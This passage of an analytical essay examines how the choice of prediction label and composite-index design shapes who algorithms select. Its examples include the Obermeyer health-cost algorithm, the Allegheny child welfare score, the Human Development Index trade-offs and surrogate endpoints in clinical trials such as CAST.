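Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

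| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the label it was trained to predict, which gives no reason to prefer one label to another. Comparing the total-cost and chronic-conditions models in the avoidable-cost column is more informative, because neither was trained to predict avoidable cost. The cost model has an advantage, since avoidable costs are part of total costs, but it captures 18.7% of them and the chronic-conditions model 18.2%, a difference that could easily be sampling error. Care programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so the avoidable-cost column is probably the closest to what the programme can change.

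A hospital that switched its label from total cost to chronic conditions would have selected patients who accounted for about the same share of avoidable costs and 41% more of the chronic conditions. It would have been somewhat worse at finding the most expensive patients, and the share of Black patients in the top group would have nearly doubled.

These results qualify Dawes's flat maximum, the finding that different reasonable weights give much the same ranking. The three predictions correlate highly and have similar overall accuracy. But their disagreements fall disproportionately on one group of patients, and an average over all patients hides this.

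### What the index of health and cost shows

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

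This is a large improvement for a change of label alone, but it is weaker evidence for composites because the test used active chronic conditions, which are close to one of the index's own components. The paper doesn't report this measure for a prediction of health alone, which might have reduced the excess as much or more. The result supports including health in the target, but it doesn't show that cost should stay there. There may be a separate case for keeping cost if the programme is also meant to save money.

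The test also leaves out undiagnosed illness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black and White patients with the same score each have four recorded conditions on average, but that doctors have missed one in five of the Black patients' conditions and one in ten of the White patients'. The true averages are then 5.0 and 4.4, yet a test on recorded conditions would show no gap. If doctors do miss more illness in Black patients, which is plausible given the barriers to care, then both the original excess of 48,772 and the remaining excess of 7,758 are too low.

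Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, show how better data can reduce this problem. They trained models of diabetes risk on a national health survey, using a label that combined a blood test with people's answers about whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. They note that with the answers alone, the models would have predicted diagnosis instead of disease, and could have underestimated the risk in groups with less access to care. Like the home-visit blood test in the theory section, the survey's blood test doesn't depend on an earlier visit to a doctor.

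### Held-out outcomes

Testing a model on new patients shows whether it predicts its label, but not whether the label was a good choice. Judging that choice requires a held-out outcome, one that the developers kept out of the target.

Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory results and vital signs, which measure how severe an illness is and not just whether someone recorded it. Among patients with the same cost-based score, Black patients were less healthy than White patients on all five measures compared: blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on other studies, the researchers say these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

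They also checked that the care programme had not changed these measurements much. The hospital used the score to choose patients for the programme, so if the programme had lowered high scorers' blood pressure, the score would have looked worse at finding sick patients than it was. Any held-out outcome that a decision can affect needs a similar check.

The main paper applies the biomarker test only to the original score. A next step would be to apply it to the index, by checking whether Black and White patients with equal index scores have equal blood sugar. This would still miss some patients, because a hospital has blood results only for those who were sent for a test.

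A held-out outcome is useful only if it does not share the target's errors. The table illustrates this with the two four-component composites from the theory section, one with a shared error of variance 0.5 and one without. It shows how each composite correlates with two possible held-out outcomes, each with its own error of variance 1.

| | Held-out outcome with the same shared error | Held-out outcome without it |
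|---|---|---|
| Composite with shared error | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Composite without shared error | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The second composite is better because it correlates with the goal at 0.89, compared with 0.76 for the first. A test on the clean outcome correctly favours the second composite, but a test on the contaminated outcome favours the first, and by a wider margin. The highest correlation in the table comes from matching a distorted target with an outcome distorted in the same way. An analyst who tries several held-out outcomes and reports the one that agrees best with the target may therefore report the least useful test.

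### How many selections depend on the weights

The original patient records are private, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset that imitates them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used it to study mixtures of the three labels. They predicted each label with a linear model and searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. The resulting weights were 0.95 for chronic conditions, 0.05 for total cost and zero for avoidable cost.

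They describe the resulting index as the "best of both worlds" because it selects a high share of Black patients while still capturing each of the outcomes fairly well. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, though, the index is close to using chronic conditions as the only label. The search also chose weights to maximise the share of Black patients, so a high share is not evidence that the index measures need better than its components do. The data are synthetic, so the exact weights may not carry over to real patients.

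A further experiment shows that a composite can favour people whom none of its components favours. Watson-Daniels and colleagues modified the data so that a protected group was concentrated in middle age. One outcome fell with age, so a model of it ranked young patients first. They varied how the other outcome changed with age, and when it rose steeply, a model of it ranked old patients first. Neither model selected many people from the protected group, but a weighted average of the two could rank middle-aged patients first. The choice of weights could also do harm, because the same method can find the weights that select the fewest people from a group, and inspecting only the separate models would not reveal either possibility.

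To measure how much the selections depend on the weights, they defined *multi-target ambiguity* as the proportion of people selected under some weights but not others. In the synthetic data it was nearly 5%. For comparison, they kept a single target and switched between models that predicted it almost equally well. This could change slightly more than 2% of selections when the target was total cost and just over 1% when it was chronic conditions.

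These percentages may not be comparable. According to the paper's formulas, the multi-target figure is a share of all patients, while the single-target figures are shares of the patients selected. With 1,000 patients and 30 places, 5% of all patients is 50 people, but 2% of those selected is less than one person. If both figures are shares of all patients, the comparison is 50 people against 20. Either way, the choice of target matters more than the choice of model. But some of the ambiguity comes from allowing weights that rely entirely on total cost, so a hospital that has already rejected cost as a label would face less of it.

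Coots and colleagues give a reason to worry less about people near a cut-off. They compared two models of diabetes risk, one with race as an input and one without, and found that 94% of people would get the same screening advice from either. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where the costs and benefits of screening roughly balance, so the choice of model changed the estimated overall benefit by only 0.2%. This reasoning applies when anyone can have the test. It does not carry over to a programme with 30 places, because the number of places determines the cut-off and the patient ranked 31st may lose a great deal.

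Watson-Daniels and colleagues also looked at *stable* selections, the people who are selected whatever the weights. When they selected the top 10% of patients, more than half were stable. They suggest that this stability should give decision-makers confidence in prioritising these patients, and it does answer the complaint that their selection depended on arbitrary weights. But stability only reflects agreement among the three outcomes, so a sick patient whom all three miss is left out whatever the weights.

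### Changing the label elsewhere in medicine

Coots and colleagues review how heart-risk calculators came to include more outcomes in their target. The Framingham Risk Score predicted only coronary heart disease. Black Americans have higher rates of heart failure than other groups, so a score that left it out could understate their overall risk. Researchers later produced a broader version that added stroke, peripheral artery disease and heart failure. The calculator that American heart associations then adopted left out heart failure, and its successor, PREVENT, restored it.

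The extra component corrects an omission, but its effect on treatment is hard to isolate. Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer American adults eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, with a larger proportion of Black adults affected than White adults. Adding a disease more common among Black Americans to the target might be expected to make more of them eligible, but the previous calculator overestimated risk in every group, and PREVENT also dropped race as an input and added a measure of local deprivation. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these changes from the change of label, whereas the three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained differed only in their labels.

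Replacing a measure of need with a measure of benefit can introduce a new distortion while removing an old one. In lung cancer screening, some models predict who will develop the disease, while another predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. The second target is closer to the purpose of screening. But Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. A model of life-years gained may therefore give Black patients lower priority because of those conditions.

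### A child welfare score and hospital injuries

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how the score's developers changed the target. The original version had two models. One predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

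A composite can also take the maximum of its components, which lets a single component determine the result. For example, parents in a custody dispute may call repeatedly about the same issue, which could give a new report a high score even if the predicted risk of removal was low.

The second version kept only the removal model. Staff had found high scores on the re-report model less convincing, and racial differences are largest at the stage when people make reports to the county. The developers had also compared both models with a held-out outcome, hospital records of children's injuries. The re-report scores added nothing to what the removal scores showed, which helped persuade the developers to simplify the target.

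Removal from home is still a decision by officials, and the developers accept that a model trained on it may predict how institutions respond to a family rather than the danger to the child. They tested this with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. They looked at hospital and emergency visits for injuries, injuries from abuse, and suicide, and included cancer as a placebo because a score that measures danger at home should not predict it.

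In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues found that among children whose risk scores were in the top 5%, 14.5 per 100 had a hospital visit for an injury, compared with 4.9 per 100 in the bottom half. For injuries from abuse, the rates were 2.0 and 0.2 per 100.

The 2019 report repeats the test for the second version. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a later hospital visit after a high-risk report with the odds after any other report. A ratio of 1 means no association.

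| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score contains information about injuries, though it was not trained to predict them. The reports in this analysis date from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced the tool, so the results are unlikely to reflect the tool's influence on investigations.

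The placebo result is less reassuring than the developers suggest. They see no strong correlation with cancer and conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. But among non-Black children the odds ratio for cancer is 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the ratio for injuries from abuse. The interval is wide, so this could be due to chance. Or the score may partly reflect how much contact a family has with hospitals and public services, which could increase recorded visits of every kind.

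The lower odds ratios for Black children also have more than one possible explanation. High-scoring Black children may be in less danger than high-scoring White children, in which case the county investigates too many Black families. Or low-scoring Black children may be in more danger than low-scoring White children, in which case it misses too many children at risk. The developers' summary of the 2020 study describes the tool as particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children, and suggests that the system may be under-protecting them. An odds ratio can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it compares children only with others in the same group. Distinguishing between them requires comparing outcomes for Black and White people with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

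Hospital records cover only part of what the county cares about, since much neglect leaves no injury to treat. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* reports on a model trained to identify abuse and neglect from the medical claims of children aged ten and under. Given one child with the outcome and one without, the model would rank the pair correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that hospital and child welfare records are only loosely related. They are therefore less likely to share all the same errors, which is useful in a test, but agreement on injuries is also weak evidence about neglect.

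### From a new ranking to a new decision

Researchers who re-analyse records usually assume that whoever ranks highest gets selected. In practice, people often make the final decision, and they may correct for a poor target or ignore rankings based on a better one.

At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors corrected very little of the algorithm's bias against Black patients, who made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

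Staff in Allegheny County seem to have done more. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% after staff used their judgment. It also cites De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed an incorrect score.

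At a selective American university, Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models of admission that placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. They then randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Both models had the same target, so the experiment does not show how officers would respond to a new one. The university also attached no automatic consequences to the score. Allegheny County investigates high-risk reports, which make up about 24% of the total, unless a supervisor gives written reasons not to. A change of target there can therefore affect decisions more directly.

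## Auditing the index: weights, scales and hidden proxies

Testing a new label on old records shows a hospital how well the label finds patients with certain outcomes, but not what its formula rewards. An auditor who has the formula and the data can determine that before anyone acts on the scores. Auditing an algorithm's target involves the same arithmetic as auditing a published index that ranks countries or universities. Much of the experience with such audits comes from these indices, because their formulas are public and critics have had time to analyze them.

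### Where a proxy can hide

The most obvious way for a hidden proxy to enter an index is through the choice of components. In 2008 the Academic Ranking of World Universities, compiled at Shanghai's Jiao Tong University, gave 90% of its weight to counts of prizewinners, highly cited researchers and articles. The other 10% took account of how many staff a university had. The ranking therefore favoured large universities, although size was not a listed component. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, warn that a policymaker might merge universities just because a popular league table favours large ones.

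A component may also measure something other than its name suggests. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe how Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated monthly income by adding up the wages received within a one-month window, so the figure partly measured the dates of paydays. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

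Double counting occurs when two components measure the same thing. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example from an index of e-business readiness. The share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88, so whatever they have in common receives both their weights. An index can also give a subject extra weight by including more variables about it. If nine variables are weighted equally, and six concern health and three concern income, health has twice the weight of income. But a high correlation doesn't prove double counting. Going online and building a website could be separate steps that both matter, and deciding whether they are requires judgment about what the components mean.

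Scaling can override the nominal weights. Suppose a composite adds two uncorrelated components with equal nominal weights and standard deviations of 10 and 1. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the first component supplies 100/101, or 99%, of the composite's variance, and the second hardly affects the ranking.

Index makers often rescale each component so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This min-max method equalises the ranges but not the spreads. If one patient's care cost $1 million and nobody else's cost more than $20,000, everyone else scores 0.02 or less on cost, and cost barely affects how they rank on the index. Standardising, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, equalises the spreads. But Paruolo and colleagues point out that it may work poorly for very skewed data, and that scores from different years aren't comparable if the mean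 and standard deviation change.

The choice of weights can decide a close case. Suppose person A scores 9 and 1 on two components, and person B scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, A gets 5 and B gets 5.5, so B ranks first. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A gets 5.8 and B gets 5.4, so A ranks first. A ranks first whenever the first weight is above 5/9, or about 0.56. A committee deciding whether to set the first weight at 0.5 or 0.6 is therefore choosing between A and B, perhaps without knowing it. Equal weights are also a choice, and the OECD handbook warns that they can disguise the lack of any evidence for the weights.

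A composite also needs a rule for how far a good score on one component can compensate for a bad score on another. In a weighted sum, A's 9 can compensate for its 1. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalises a very low score more heavily. With equal weights, it gives A a score of 3 and B about 5.5. A moves ahead only if the first component has more than about three-quarters of the weight.

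Missing data are easy to overlook because the rule for handling them may not appear in the formula. Suppose higher scores mean worse health, and a patient scores 2 on two standardised components but never had the blood test that provides the third. Averaging the two known scores gives 2. Entering zero for the test, which is the average on a standardised scale, gives 1.33. On a min-max scale, the same zero would treat the missing result as the healthiest in the sample. Patients without a blood test are often those who seldom see a doctor, so entering zero can make the index reflect access to care even though the developers designed it not to. Estimating the missing result from the other components does not fix this if those components share an error.

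### Nominal weights and actual influence

An auditor can measure how much each component influences the final score. The *effective weight* of component i in a composite C is

εᵢ = cov(wᵢYᵢ, C) / var(C)

Effective weights sum to one. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 1, they are 0.99 and 0.01. An effective weight can be negative if a component tends to be low when the total is high.

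Standardising an index's components doesn't make their effective weights match their nominal ones, because effective weights also depend on how the components correlate. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to standardised scores for publications, teaching and administrative work. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the effective weights are 0.23 for publications and 0.39 for each of the others. A lecturer who scores well on teaching probably also scores well on administration, and so gains on both components.

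Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure a component's influence by the proportion of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if the component were held fixed. When the component and the composite are linearly related, this is their squared correlation. For the dean's index it is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for teaching, from which they conclude that teaching counts about three times as much as publications. The ratio of their effective weights is only 1.7. The squared correlations for teaching and administration each include all the variation the two components share, so it is counted twice. Auditors should therefore state which measure they use.

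They applied their measure to six published indices. The table shows results for three of them: the 2009 Human Development Index (HDI), the 2008 university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement, and the Sustainable Society Index.

| Index | Component | Nominal weight | Proportion of variance removed by fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI 2009 | Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| | Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
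| | School enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| | GDP per person | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Times Higher 2008 | Academics' opinions | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| | Employers' opinions | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| | Staff-student ratio | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| | Citations per staff member | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Sustainable Society | Sustainable use of resources | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| | Sustainable world | 0.29 | 0.06 |

In the HDI, school enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. All four components correlate with one another at 0.70 or more, so each ranks countries in much the same order, and the weights are "little more than cosmetic". This is another example of Dawes's flat maximum. In the university ranking, employers' opinions have half the nominal weight of the staff-student ratio but far more influence, probably because employers and academics admire the same universities. The two sustainability components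 have equal weights, but one has almost no influence because of negative correlations among the index's components.

Changing the weights often can't fix this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated, for five of the indices, the weights that would give each component its stated importance. For four of them, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a better result on that component would lower the total. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a workable solution, with weights of 0.16 and 0.41 for the two components in the table.

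Their comparison is somewhat harsh. Even if components are standardised and uncorrelated, one with a nominal weight of 0.4 contributes four times as much variance as one with a weight of 0.2, because variance depends on the square of the weight. Some mismatch is therefore built into the measure. Low influence can also be harmless. If every hospital in a ranking is equally safe, safety does not affect the order, but it should still count heavily against a hospital that becomes unsafe.

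### The price of a year of life

Influence on a ranking is only one thing to check. The HDI, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Until 2010 it was an arithmetic mean. Since that allowed a high score on one component to make up fully for a low score on another, the 2010 edition changed to a geometric mean:

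HDI = (L × E × I)^(1/3)

L, E and I are the scores for life expectancy, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The income score uses the logarithm of income. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year.

The formula for this follows from the definition. Let y be income and ℓ life expectancy, with y₀ and ℓ₀ the lowest values on their scales. One more year of life raises L by a proportion 1/(ℓ − ℓ₀). One more dollar raises I by a proportion 1/(y × ln(y/y₀)). A geometric mean treats equal proportional changes in its components alike, so the value of a year in dollars is the first proportion divided by the second:

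value of a year = y × ln(y/y₀) / (ℓ − ℓ₀)

The value approaches zero as income approaches the bottom of the scale. Ravallion found that it was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country. That was less than 0.3% of average income there. It was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, whereas the highest income was 460 times the lowest.

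He also found that the change to a geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life, measured in income, in all but eight of 169 countries. The change was meant to make it harder for one component to make up for another. With the same scales, the value under the geometric mean equals the value under the arithmetic mean multiplied by I/L, the income score divided by the life expectancy score, so it falls wherever a country scores lower on income than on life expectancy. A geometric mean gives the most weight to the weakest component, which in poor countries was usually income. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion's longer article, adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

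In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the formula against Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi, who had drawn on Ravallion's work to argue that it made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez calculated that the formula lowered Africa's average from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world's. He also objected to reading the trade-offs as values of life. The HDI measures capabilities, or what people are able to do and be, and in his view the trade-offs show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries.

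Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that this was inconsistent, because the objection to the old formula had also been about trade-offs. He proposed an index developed by Chakravarty, which also limits compensation but has less extreme trade-offs. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, while the HDI gives more sensible rankings. According to *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, the rival formulas mostly rank countries alike.

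Rodríguez's defence is reasonable while people use the index only to describe countries. But a government that tried to raise its HDI would act on the index's trade-offs, whatever they are supposed to mean. By Ravallion's figures, Zimbabwe's HDI would rise if the country cut life expectancy by a year and raised income by $0.52 a person. An algorithm with an index as its target always acts on the trade-offs, because it uses the target to make decisions.

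The same 2010 HDI did best of the six indices in Paruolo and colleagues' audit, because its three components had equal weights and almost equal influence. The two audits can both be right, since Paruolo and colleagues compared countries, where long lives and high incomes go together and the weights matter little, while Ravallion considered a choice within one country, where a policy may raise one component and lower another. Anyone auditing a target that will be used to choose between policies or product changes should therefore calculate how much gain in the other components would offset a loss in each one, even if the ranking hardly changes with the weights.

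### Varying every choice at once

Trade-offs and effective weights describe a composite as its makers built it. Sensitivity analysis examines how its results would change if they had made other reasonable choices. The OECD handbook demonstrates the method on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries by eight indicators, including patents, internet use and schooling.

The analyst begins by listing the uncertain choices and assigning a probability to each option:

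- **Missing data:** estimate the value from a correlated indicator, or enter zero.
- **Scaling:** use min-max, standardise, or leave the raw values.
- **Components:** keep all eight indicators, or drop one. Each of these nine possibilities has the same probability.
- **Compensation:** use a weighted sum, a geometric mean, or a non-compensatory rule that compares countries in pairs by adding up the weights of the indicators on which each does better.
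- **Weights:** let experts distribute a fixed number of points, derive weights from experts' comparisons of indicators in pairs, or let each country's own data determine its weights.

A computer then draws one option from each list at random, builds the index and ranks the countries. The analyst has to exclude combinations that don't work, such as a geometric mean of standardised scores, because about half of those scores are negative. After many repetitions, each country has a range of ranks. The analyst also calculates how many places countries move on average from the original ranking, and estimates how much of the variation in ranks comes from each choice. This shows where a better argument or better data would most reduce the uncertainty. The choices are varied together because they interact. For example, a missing value set to zero means something different on each scale.

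Changing only the compensation rule can greatly alter a country's rank. The handbook ranks 23 countries under each of the three rules, with equal weights throughout. South Korea comes fifth with a weighted sum, ninth with the non-compensatory rule and sixteenth with a geometric mean. It had many patents but very low figures for internet use and royalties, which a geometric mean penalises. Countries move three places on average between the weighted sum and the geometric mean, but Hungary doesn't move at all, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular country.

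According to the handbook, a robust composite isn't necessarily a sensible one. The handbook's analysis covers only the options listed, so a stable rank can still be wrong. The probabilities assigned to those options are also a matter of judgment, and including many similar options can make a ranking look robust.

### Asking what the composite measures

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach took the idea from psychology, education and political science and applied it to algorithms. They distinguish seven kinds of validity, along with reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results. The table turns each into a question about a composite, with an example based on theirs.

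| Kind | Question for a composite | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | If nothing relevant has changed, does the score stay about the same? | A teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the field? | A chief executive should have a different social and economic status from a barista |
| Content validity | Do the components cover the chosen meaning of the goal, and nothing else? | Income alone understates the status of a wealthy artist who earns little |
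| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with measures already shown to be sound? | A teacher had a low score but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score track something that it shouldn't? | A measure of social and economic status should not correlate perfectly with gender |
| Predictive validity | Does the score predict related outcomes that are not among its components? | A measure of height should predict weight to some extent |
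| Hypothesis validity | Does the score support what researchers already know about the goal? | People of lower status tend to have worse health |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people use the score? | Schools manipulated their teachers' scores, and teachers taught to the test |

Content validity also covers how the components are combined. If a care programme needs patients who are both very ill and able to take part, a sum is the wrong structure, because a high score for illness can offset a low score for ability to take part.

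The convergent question needs the same caution as a held-out outcome, because the other measure may share the composite's errors. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developers count a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool built on arrests. Both tools would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes. The discriminant question is more useful for finding such shared errors. An auditor of a health index could check whether, among patients with the same results on home-visit blood tests, scores rise with the number of clinics nearby.

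An audit can also go out of date. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) lists changes in the population and strategic responses to a model's predictions among the threats to reliability. Auditors can't fully answer the consequential question until people are using the score.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, to be argued from evidence. This is sensible but leaves a developer free to answer every question about validity in the composite's favour. Writing down beforehand which results would count against the composite makes that harder.

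### Does a composite expose its trade-offs or bury them?

Supporters of composites can point out that every target contains trade-offs. A hospital that uses cost alone has given every other outcome a weight of zero, perhaps without discussing it. Once a formula gives cost a weight of 0.4 and chronic conditions 0.6, a patient group can argue for 0.3 and 0.7. Ravallion could calculate the monetary value that the HDI implicitly assigns to a year of life in Zimbabwe only because the index's formula and data were public.

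An index's formula can be public without its trade-offs being well understood. According to Ravallion, the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed the trade-offs in their own index, which was then in its twentieth edition. Paruolo and colleagues quote a similar complaint from a report by Stiglitz and others, that index makers often present their weights openly but seldom justify the value judgments they imply. Trade-offs also multiply as components are added, from one between two components to 45 among ten. According to the OECD handbook, experts can sensibly distribute points among at most 10 to 12 indicators, and more than this can cause them serious cognitive stress. Jacobs and Wallach note that the full mathematical details of COMPAS are not even readily available, although its documentation describes the method as objective.

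People can challenge the trade-offs in a composite only if its owner publishes the scales and the missing-data rule along with the weights, and states what they imply in units that people can judge. For example, it is easier to dispute the statement that one avoidable hospital stay counts as much as $8,000 of spending than to dispute a weight of 0.4. A composite with three components and a page of such statements is also easier to challenge than one with fifteen components and a technical appendix.

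### Dashboards, constraints and ranges of weights

One alternative is to keep the outcomes separate and show them side by side on a dashboard, for instance as bars or traffic lights. Ravallion (2010), in *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, takes it as agreed that poverty has several dimensions, but asks whether they should therefore be added up into one index. A dashboard shows that person A has a 9 and a 1, which a combined score of 5 conceals. It works well for a board choosing among five programmes, but it can't rank 50,000 patients. And as Schmidt and Kaplan argued about job performance, anyone who chooses from it still applies weights, which nobody else can inspect.

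Constraints directly limit how far a high score on one component can compensate for a low score on another. If the rules require at least 3 on the second component, A is excluded whatever the weights. Constraints suit outcomes that the owner is unwilling to trade, such as serious complications, whose rate can be capped. They also protect against a search that raises one component by sacrificing another, if the protected outcome can be measured. But a threshold treats 2.9 and 3.0 as completely different and ignores the difference between 3 and 9. Setting the threshold is as much a value judgment as setting a weight, and a strict threshold may exclude everybody.

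The third option is to keep the composite but publish the results for a range of weights, leaving out any that nobody would defend. The owner might report that B ranks first when the first component has less than 56% of the weight, and that A ranks first when it has more. Readers can then see whether their disagreement about weights affects the decision. Watson-Daniels and colleagues' multi-target ambiguity summarises the same information for a whole population.

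A hospital could combine these methods by excluding patients for whom the programme would be unsafe, ranking the rest by a composite with a few components, and enrolling those who make the list under every weighting in the published range. Its doctors could then review the patients whose place depends on the weights, looking at each component separately. They should also review a random sample of patients who rank low under every weighting, in case some have an illness that none of the components measures.

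## Clinical trials: surrogate and composite endpoints

An audit can show what a formula rewards, but finding out whether acting on it will achieve the goal takes an experiment. Medicine has the longest record of experiments that compare early outcomes with late ones. A clinical trial's endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge the treatment. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, distinguish direct measures of how patients feel, function and survive from indirect ones such as laboratory results and scans. Direct measures can take many years to collect and require many patients. Researchers therefore often use an earlier, indirect measure as a surrogate, or combine several kinds of event into a composite endpoint so that they can run a smaller trial.

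### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them, a surrogate endpoint, would save lives. According to the design summary published by Veeva, the investigators began enrolling patients in June 1987. They first gave the drugs openly and then randomised only the patients who responded, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

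In April 1989 the investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped two of its three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the deaths after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
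| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| **All deaths** | **63 (8.3%)** | **26 (3.5%)** |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.4 times the rate of those on placebo, and most of the extra deaths came from the cause the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when excess deaths led them to stop that part of the trial early too.

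A broader set of early outcomes would not have revealed the danger. The two groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks, angina or the need for heart surgery. The drugs and the placebo would have scored about the same on an index of these outcomes, and the drugs would have scored higher if the index had also included the suppression of irregular beats.

### Prentice's criterion

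Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. A test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the final outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, gives his main condition as

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate at which patients reach the final outcome at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to t, and Z is the treatment. Among patients with the same surrogate history, this rate must not depend on treatment. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the final outcome, and that any effect of treatment on the surrogate change the average risk of the final outcome.

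An invented example shows why the main condition requires more than correlation. Suppose 10% of cancer patients die if their tumour shrinks and 30% die if it doesn't, and a drug raises the share of tumours that shrink from 40% to 60%. If the condition holds, deaths fall from 22% to 18%. Now suppose the drug is also toxic and adds five percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death. Then 15% of treated patients die if their tumour shrinks and 35% die if it doesn't, so overall deaths rise from 22% to 23%. In both cases the drug shrinks the same number of tumours, and shrinkage predicts survival equally well. The difference appears only when we compare treated and untreated patients with the same tumour response.

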